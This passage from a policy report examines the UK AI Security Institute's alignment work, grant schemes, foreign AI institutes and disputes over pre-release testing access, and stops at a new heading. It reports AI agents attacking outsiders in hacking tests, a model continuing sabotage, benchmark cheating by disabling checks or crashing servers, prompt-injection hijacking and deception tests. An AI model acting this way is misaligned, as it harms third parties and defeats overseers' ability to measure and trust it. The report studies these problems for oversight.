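The Alignment Project needed the same judgement, because its sponsors screened applications, helped applicants rewrite their proposals and supervised the projects. The second round probably stalled because those people had left. If so, a government that stops doing alignment research will soon find it harder to fund research by others, so in practice the choice is how much of each to do.

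### What outsiders do better

A government can fund people it would struggle to hire. Few economics professors at Yale would join the British civil service, whatever it pays, but one of them accepted a grant from the fund. The 800 applications suggest that many specialists were at least willing to try alignment research, as the Alignment Team had hoped. Grants also spread the risk, because the 60 projects won't all fail if debate turns out not to work.

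Resolution hopes to avoid some of the weaknesses of grants. Sixty teams in eight countries will seldom meet, and a university project of a year or so may end just as it gets interesting. Resolution also got its money faster, six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project announced its winners more than five months after applications closed, but its staff had 800 proposals to review, while Coefficient Giving had one, from people with long records in the field.

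Resolution has drawbacks, some of which its founders admit. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a large new employer will hire them away from other organisations, as Resolution already has from the institute. It doesn't plan to train people who need much mentoring, whereas a fund can pay for PhD students and postdocs. Resolution also has a single funder for now, and ministers can't ask it to look into something. It has a small budget for funding other researchers, and people who used to award the government's grants may soon be awarding these.

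In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) argue that the institute should not make grants. They consider technical staff its most critical asset and say it must not overstretch them. They think it should do what only it can do "rather than, for example, becoming a research funder". For big bets, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do, they suggest a partnership with ARIA, in which the institute would help set priorities and lend its technical teams.

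The worry about staff time is reasonable, though the advice comes a little late because the institute had already run three grant schemes. Suppose a sponsor spent four working days on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the first sift took an hour per application. That makes about 500 working days, or more than two years of one person's time, before any project has started. This is a small amount of work for an institute with over 100 technical staff to direct £27m, but it was probably a heavy burden for the Alignment Team, which also had its own theoretical research to do.

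Handing the administration to ARIA would deal with some of that, but someone would still have to sift the proposals, which takes people who can tell a promising idea about debate from a hopeless one. In Cavanaugh and Camilleri's version, the institute advises and another body pays. That keeps the expertise involved and seems better than the institute either running a fund alone or giving up on grants.

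### Does company money choose the questions?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS all earn money from the systems that alignment researchers worry about, so their backing of the fund invites suspicion. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5m does not "influence the existing process" and only lets the fund afford more already vetted projects.

OpenAI couldn't have shaped the questions or the applications, because shortlisted applicants had to submit their full proposals by 15 October 2025 and the company announced its contribution the following February. Anthropic and AWS backed the fund from the start, so the dates don't rule out their influence. Under the rules, each funder may also score full applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. The institute decides on publication limits case by case, depending on who is paying, and it warned that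 projects with venture capital might face extra limits to protect commercial information.

Some members of the advisory board, which guides the fund's research focus, also have ties to AI developers or grant recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, which won a grant. The institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it did not mention Bengio's advisory role when it presented LawZero's project as an example of the fund's work.

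Companies therefore had ways to influence the choice, but the published examples don't look like projects picked to improve the companies' current products or make their plans look good. LawZero wants a system with as little agency as possible, while the companies are selling agents. The economists hope to help policymakers as well as developers with rules for AI that is already in use. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* also says that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the field underrates. A proper test would compare the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted proposals that lost and check whether a company's scores changed any result, but only the funders have the records to do that.

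Influence over who does which research is more plausible. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that might matter if today's methods fail. Irving holds a similar view, and it is probably good advice for a theorist. But it would leave companies to do most of the research on their own models, which is where an independent researcher is most likely to find something embarrassing to them.

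Researchers who leave for a nonprofit don't get away from AI money either. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500m in late 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any return would go to charity and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Resolution hopes for more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who will become rich when Anthropic lists on the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety funding depends on such listings. Researchers who left partly to be free to criticise AI companies may come to rely on donors whose wealth rises with those companies' share prices.

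Taxes are the only funding source here that doesn't depend on how well AI companies do. That is a good reason to spend tax money first on testing companies' models and publishing the results, the work a company would least like to pay for.

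## What do other governments' institutes do about alignment?

Outside Britain, government AI institutes mostly test what models can do and how easily people can misuse or hijack them. The US centre, which is closest to the companies that build the strongest models, has published no alignment evaluation. Canada and Australia help fund alignment research by others, and the European Union requires developers to study the risk of misalignment themselves.

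### The US centre's mandate

The US centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name means little, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order gives both terms the same definition for now.

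NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks. The centre makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, compares American systems with those of adversaries, and helps write voluntary standards. It also represents the US abroad against regulation that it considers burdensome. Its evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

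None of the tasks mentions alignment, and until recently the word "demonstrable" would have excluded most alignment work. That reading became harder to defend after July 2026, when agents in the UK institute's hacking tests attacked real people they had not been told to attack.

One of the centre's tasks, looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, comes close to alignment work. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, like the passwords in the UK institute's auditing game, and similar methods might find both. But the task covers only behaviour that a foreign developer planted, not a hidden habit that an American model acquired by accident.

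### Money, staff and publications

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the centre's budget at $10m a year, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15m for 2026. The difference is a $10m loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer also reports that the UK has almost six times the $15m, and that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

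The centre does have people who understand alignment. As of July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models and helped invent debate as a training method. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. Two former officials told AP that officials have also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

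One bill in Congress would raise the centre's funding to $20m and write its role into law, and a draft of another would authorise $100m and have the centre license the private firms that audit AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better. The centre would probably need a new instruction as well as more money to test alignment.

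The centre has kept publishing some work, although AP reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. Administration officials told it in June to stop issuing model assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but at least two assessments of Chinese models came out in July. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, the centre asked for comments on how to measure a form of capability called uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what people can do.

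The public record also covers only part of the centre's work. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some of these evaluations may have looked at how models behave when nobody is pushing them. But the stated purpose was national security, and a model without its safeguards is better suited to testing capabilities than to testing how the released product will behave.

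### Do any of its published tests measure behaviour?

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has sections on overall capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on alignment. The safeguards section reports how often the model refused harmful requests. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose.

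The agent security section comes closer to alignment. In "agent hijacking", an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. The centre's private test puts a model in a simulated office and plants such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks succeeded more often when the centre's software searched for new ones tailored to the model, though it resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested.

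A hijacked agent's harmful aim comes from the attacker, so the agent is misaligned only in the loose sense that it has stopped doing what its user intended. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, and it counts an action provoked by an attacker's hidden text as instructed. By that definition, hijacking tests are security tests, and the centre's published evaluations don't test for events like the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 in July.

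The centre came closest to measuring a model's own tendencies in its September 2025 study of three DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is an odd alignment result, because a Chinese model that repeats party narratives may be acting as its developer intends.

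### Cheating as a measurement problem

The centre has found models breaking the spirit of their instructions, and it handled this quite differently from the UK institute. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a tool they built to search the centre's old test transcripts for cheating.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts with a success due to cheating |
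|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Disabled the checks that would have failed their work | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

All four shares are lower bounds. They aren't directly comparable with the UK institute's higher figures of 7.8–14.1%, because the UK institute counted every attempt to cheat, while the US centre counted only successful cheating and used different tasks.

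Under Hamin and Edelman's definition, a model cheats when it solves a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid, whether or not it broke a rule or should have known better. In NIST's companion page, *Background*, the centre calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of instructions "a separate and important issue" but does not discuss it further. The UK institute studied that willingness.

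Suppose a model is asked to exploit a particular flaw but crashes the server instead, and the test counts this as a success. A capability tester would discard the result and close the loophole, while an alignment tester would want to know whether the model noticed that this wasn't what people wanted, and whether it would do the same in real work. Hamin and Edelman advise testers to set clear rules and remove loopholes. This makes capability scores fairer, particularly to models that follow the intent of a task and lose points for it, but it also removes the ambiguous situations in which the UK institute saw the most misbehaviour.

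According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tested for cheating directly by building versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The UK institute saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating in the five models it tested, so the trend may depend on the tasks.

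### US research money outside the centre

The federal government funds alignment-related research mainly through other agencies. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for a programme on interpretability (working out what a model is doing internally), control and robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it together with the centre and the National Science Foundation. The plan doesn't specify a budget for the programme.

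Earlier programmes addressed some of the same problems. The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, announced in 2023, offered $20m in grants, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. TrojAI, run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, looked for ways to detect hidden triggers in trained models. DARPA's GARD programme worked on defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems.

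Most of this money went to protecting systems from human attackers or making them reliable. That work can help with alignment, though it isn't aimed at it. For example, a method that finds a trigger planted by a spy might also find one that training produced by chance. But nobody plants the kind of misalignment that worries the UK's theorists, so it may have no trigger to find.

NIST is moving towards control. It plans guidance on agents that act outside their intended scope and a task group on monitoring and containing them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The guidance is for companies that train or test agents, which would have to apply it themselves.

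### The European Union

Unlike the institutes, the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power over developers. Under the AI Act, companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk. On the Act's original timetable, the Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, since August 2026.

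The code of practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to changes in its goals among the possible sources. It asks developers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

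The EU has the strongest rule on alignment of the governments covered here, but it leaves most of the testing to the companies. The EU's AI Office does not rely on them entirely. In 2025 it issued a tender of about €9m for outside technical help, with loss of control as one of the subjects. It will need that help to judge how much it can conclude when a developer's tests find no problems.

### Canada, Australia, Asia and China

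| Country | Main work | Closest it comes to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Research grants and projects chosen by government | Pays for alignment research through CIFAR |
| Australia | A new institute, announced in November 2025 | Backs the UK's Alignment Project |
| Japan | Guidance on evaluating AI systems and handling incidents | Asks whether people can see and contain what a system does |
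| Singapore | Research, and leading joint tests | Led tests of whether agents leak information |
| South Korea | Research and testing inside a state electronics institute | Took part in the network's tests of agents |
| China | A network of universities and laboratories | One member tested models for deception and self-replication |

Canada does the most to fund alignment. Its institute, founded in November 2024 with C$50m over five years, gave C$27m to a research programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which chooses among projects that academics propose. An early grant funded work on alignment through debate, the method the UK's theorists studied. A separate stream at the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities, whereas the UK institute has had to manage both kinds of research within one organisation. Australia's institute, which received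 A$29.9m from the government, is too new to have much of a record.

Japan AISI approaches alignment by asking what happens after a system misbehaves, and bases its incident-response framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It argues that existing frameworks don't deal with AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control, and that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may have to shut everything down. The framework therefore adds two criteria for evaluating a system, observability (whether people can see what it is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it).

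Japan AISI argues in its slides for looking beyond pre-release tests, because an AI system's behaviour develops through contact with real users, data and tools, and testers can't fully determine it beforehand. The UK institute's alignment testers have reached a similar conclusion because convincing simulations are hard to build. Japan's answer is to evaluate how ready the organisation is to respond. This works for a misaligned model, a hacked one or an ordinary fault, but it doesn't show which is likely.

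Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has influenced the joint tests more than its size would suggest. South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute and has a legal basis in the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented itself to foreign governments in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no large testing staff of its own. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of leading models for seven risks, including strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between agents. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Most were green on deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were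 yellow. The UK institute's work on autonomous systems covers the same subjects, and the Shanghai tests examined behaviour in more depth than anything the US centre has published. However, the laboratory also builds models, so its tests are weaker as independent evidence.

### The network's joint tests

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with Britain, the US, the EU, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea as its first members. It has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods.

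- November 2024: the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on inventing facts and on its performance in several languages.
- Early 2025: members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay and Kiswahili, on subjects such as privacy, crime and resistance to jailbreaks. Protections were often somewhat weaker outside English, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones, so people had to check their marks.
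- July 2025: members tested agents. Singapore led a part on leaking sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK led a part on hacking. Settings such as the limit on text and the number of attempts could affect the results, and testers learned more from reading all of an agent's steps than from its final answer.

The US centre's own reports show why it is useful to compare testing methods. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolding and computing limits. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that its developer had supplied. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, the centre scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own July assessment. About two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2,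 a gap nearly three times the standard error of the earlier score. Testers who differ this much over whether an attack works could differ far more over whether a model meant to deceive someone.

None of the three exercises focused on alignment. The tests of whether agents leak information came closest, since an agent can leak a customer's details carelessly, with no attacker involved. The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, covered only hacking. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

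The network started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute says the change reflects a commitment to "rigorous, evidence‑driven approaches". In practice, the new name favours work that members can already measure. Alignment evaluations could fit under it once testers agree on methods, but the theoretical work in Britain and Canada would not. The name is weak evidence of the network's scope, though, since the UK institute dropped "safety" from its own name and kept its alignment work. The agenda is better evidence, and when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it continued a list of good practices and open questions in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute.

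### Why most institutes stay with capability and security

The US centre's limited work on alignment has more to do with its mandate than with a lack of skill, since it employs one of the field's best-known researchers. Ministers and officials want to know whether a Chinese model is catching up and whether a new release will help hackers, and the answers are fairly directly useful in export policy and defence. They have no clear way to act on a finding that a model continues sabotage in 14% of artificial test runs.

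The US centre uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which a rise of 400 points means that a model's odds of solving a task are ten times higher. With this scale, the centre can plot the trend in American models over several years and show how far behind a Chinese model is. No measure of propensities is as well established. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they are booking a flight. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who checks every step will notice.

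There is a good case for small public bodies leaving alignment alone. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that companies lack, so government testers add the most in those areas. Many alignment findings also apply across countries. If Britain finds that a model attacks outsiders when it gets stuck, Japan doesn't need to repeat the work. But only people who know Japanese can check the model's protections in Japanese. A cursory alignment test may also be worse than none if officials take a clean result as proof of safety.

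By this argument, not every government needs to build a simulated AI company, but institutes still have no good reason to ignore behaviour that capability tests have already recorded. The US centre has thousands of words of agent transcripts for every score it publishes and a tool for searching them, so counting actions outside the permitted scope would take little work. The UK institute searched its own old transcripts in a similar way after the July incident. Any institute that gives hacking agents an internet connection also needs to know, for its own protection, whether they will attack only their assigned targets.

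Other governments' institutes also depend heavily on the UK institute. If they leave alignment tests to it, most government evidence on how leading models behave will come from one body with voluntary access to those models, and no second institute will rerun its tests as the joint exercises rerun capability tests.

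## Can an institute judge alignment when companies control access?

An alignment tester needs more from a developer than a capability tester does. A capability tester needs little beyond the model with its filters off. An alignment tester also wants to read the model's reasoning, compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, know how the developer trained it, and have time to look for rare behaviour. The developer controls most of this, and no British law obliges it to share any.

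### What testers need from the developer

In their sabotage study, Souly and colleagues could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not GPT-5's. They also left GPT-5 out of their checks on how real the simulation looked. Their finding of no sabotage is therefore much weaker evidence about OpenAI's model than about Anthropic's.

Access to reasoning has since improved. When the institute studied cheating in July 2026, it lacked full access to GPT-5.5's reasoning. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had full access to the reasoning of every model in their Mythos 5 investigation, including GPT-5.5, presumably because OpenAI had agreed to show more. The researchers write that reading the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the July incident "at all", though they had no clear way to verify text written by the models they were investigating. A capability tester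 needs the reasoning mainly to rule out cheating or sandbagging.

Records of real use are harder to get. Souly and colleagues used the institute's logs, which all came from Sonnet 4.5. So when they asked a model other than Sonnet 4.5 to tell a real log from a simulated one, the two logs came from different models, which may have affected the answers. Only a developer has logs of sensitive research inside an AI company. Likewise, only OpenAI could replay its staff's coding tasks, or count how often models in its internal traffic reason that they are in a simulation.

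The Mythos 5 investigation mainly lacked information about training. Järviniemi and colleagues call the evidence for their suspicion about the training "relatively indirect" and recommend that people with detailed knowledge of it look further. For now those people are mostly Anthropic's staff, and outsiders have to trust what they report.

In other respects the institute was in an unusually strong position. It had run the July test itself, so it already held the transcripts. Under an agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organisation could study them unredacted, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Even with the transcripts and full access to the model's reasoning, the institute couldn't determine why the model behaved as it did.

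Time matters because a hurried alignment test usually makes a model look better than it is. The attack rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra came from the institute's first simulation and was less than half the rate in the improved one. Early versions of a model can also become unavailable. Souly and colleagues had to run one comparison on the released Opus 4.5 because they could no longer use the preview.

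### What the law lets an institute demand

Britain's institute can't demand any of this. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in September 2026 that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. No British regulator can test a model before release or block the release of one it thinks is too dangerous.

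In a written answer from April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. The government had earlier committed to binding rules for the most powerful models and to a statutory footing for the institute, according to Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so it might not have included a right to demand access to models.

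Before the 2024 election, Members of Parliament (MPs) were worried that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, despite agreeing to do so at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. Access later became much better. In the summer of 2026, Narayan said Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He also said ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public.

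The US centre also relies on agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the US government has other ways to press companies. In June President Trump ordered a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said later that month that the process did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reported, but the White House was already asking the company to stagger a release. Two weeks earlier it had sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Companies that have seen export controls used on a competitor will take a request from Washington more seriously than one from London.

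### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only, without first letting the UK institute test it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did give access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but noted that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

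On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* carried the story the same day, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was also one of the officials who had told the US centre to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

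A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra a few weeks before, unless American agencies had finished reviewing Astra first.

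It is also unclear whether the request explains why the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the request, but Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic told the institute only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The cause matters for the remedy, because a British law could change a company's choice much more easily than an American government's policy.

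The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping the talks. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

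Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap began by the launch on 1 September and ended before 23 October, when the institute published results from 300 runs of the model with its full reasoning. So the dispute delayed testing of Mythos 5.1 but didn't prevent it.

Delay still harms alignment work, because a developer can change a model most easily before release. The sabotage tests also address a threat that begins inside the company, which may be using a model for its own research before any outsider has seen it. Testing just before public release may be too late for that threat.

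### Do outside findings change anything?

An outside tester is most useful when it finds something the developer has not published. The institute itself discovered the July attack by Mythos 5 and disclosed it a week later. But a few days before that disclosure, Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI had also disclosed one in July. Both companies were willing to publish embarrassing incidents without an institute forcing them to.

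The institute added comparisons between the companies. It also offered less flattering interpretations, notably of Astra's attacks on outsiders and of the better scores of Anthropic's newer models. On the central question of the July incident, the institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion.

It is harder to show that such findings change what companies do.

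| Finding | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ways round models' safeguards | The UK institute | Breaking the safeguards of later models took its testers much longer |
| Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that it found in its own history | The UK institute, before release | Anthropic released the model and printed the result |
| Astra attacked targets outside its task | The UK institute, before release | OpenAI released the model and printed the first figure |
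| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI scrapped the release |

The evidence is best for safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The government said in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions this alongside the institute's work with companies. But developers had their own reasons to improve, so the institute can't take credit for all of the gain.

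OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a poor alignment result can stop a release. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at the company, told MPs that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is fair evidence, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it.

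There seems to be no public case of an institute's alignment finding stopping a release. Some findings may have led developers to change a model without outsiders knowing, because institutes report results to developers privately. Alignment findings are also harder to act on than jailbreaks. A company can train against a jailbreak or add a filter within days, but nobody has a tested fix for a model whose own reasoning leads it to attack. The developer can delay the release, restrict the model, or publish the result and release the model anyway.

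The institute's dependence on goodwill could also make it go easy on developers. Its publications show little sign of this and include some of the worst results on record for both companies, but nobody outside can check what it chose not to publish. Personal ties are a related worry. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, which helps to fund the Alignment Project.

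### METR as a third reviewer

The UK institute and Anthropic had worked closely on Mythos 5, so an independent review was worth having. In October the institute said it was giving METR the transcripts and the relevant access to carry one out. METR had done similar work with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, when they investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

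The White House request concerned British testers, so a reviewer like METR, an American nonprofit, might have kept its access while the institute lost it. METR also gets deeper access than a visiting tester normally would. Anthropic gave it internal data and documents to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research explained most of the acceleration. This matters for alignment because the more research the models do, the more harm a model that sabotages research could cause.

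But Anthropic removed confidential material before METR's report became public. When the Commons business committee asked for the full version, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, refused on 4 December, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

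Byrne's argument seems right, and it applies to institutes as well. A reviewer who sees everything but can't show it asks the public for the same trust the company used to ask for. That is still an improvement, since the reviewer isn't selling the model. The improvement would be greater if a second public body could check the reviewer's evidence in private.

### Putting evaluators inside the companies

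In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to every frontier AI company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such access would include nearly everything the UK institute lacked in its Mythos 5 investigation. Anthropic said it would adopt the measure on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

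As long as access is voluntary, a company chooses which evaluators to admit and can withdraw access after a bad report. Evaluators who work among a company's staff for years may also start to think like them.

Anthropic has also asked for legislation. Its June 2026 framework, aimed mainly at the US government, calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including loss of control, and for an agency that could block or withdraw a model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500m from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

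In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei means them as a minimum, but objects that he has to believe careful management can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. thezvi also calls the standards Anthropic sets for itself "still woefully inadequate". If so, a law that made every company as careful as Anthropic would not be enough. The objection deserves an answer because the UK institute has shown that careful companies can still train models like Mythos 5.

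### A British law or an international agreement

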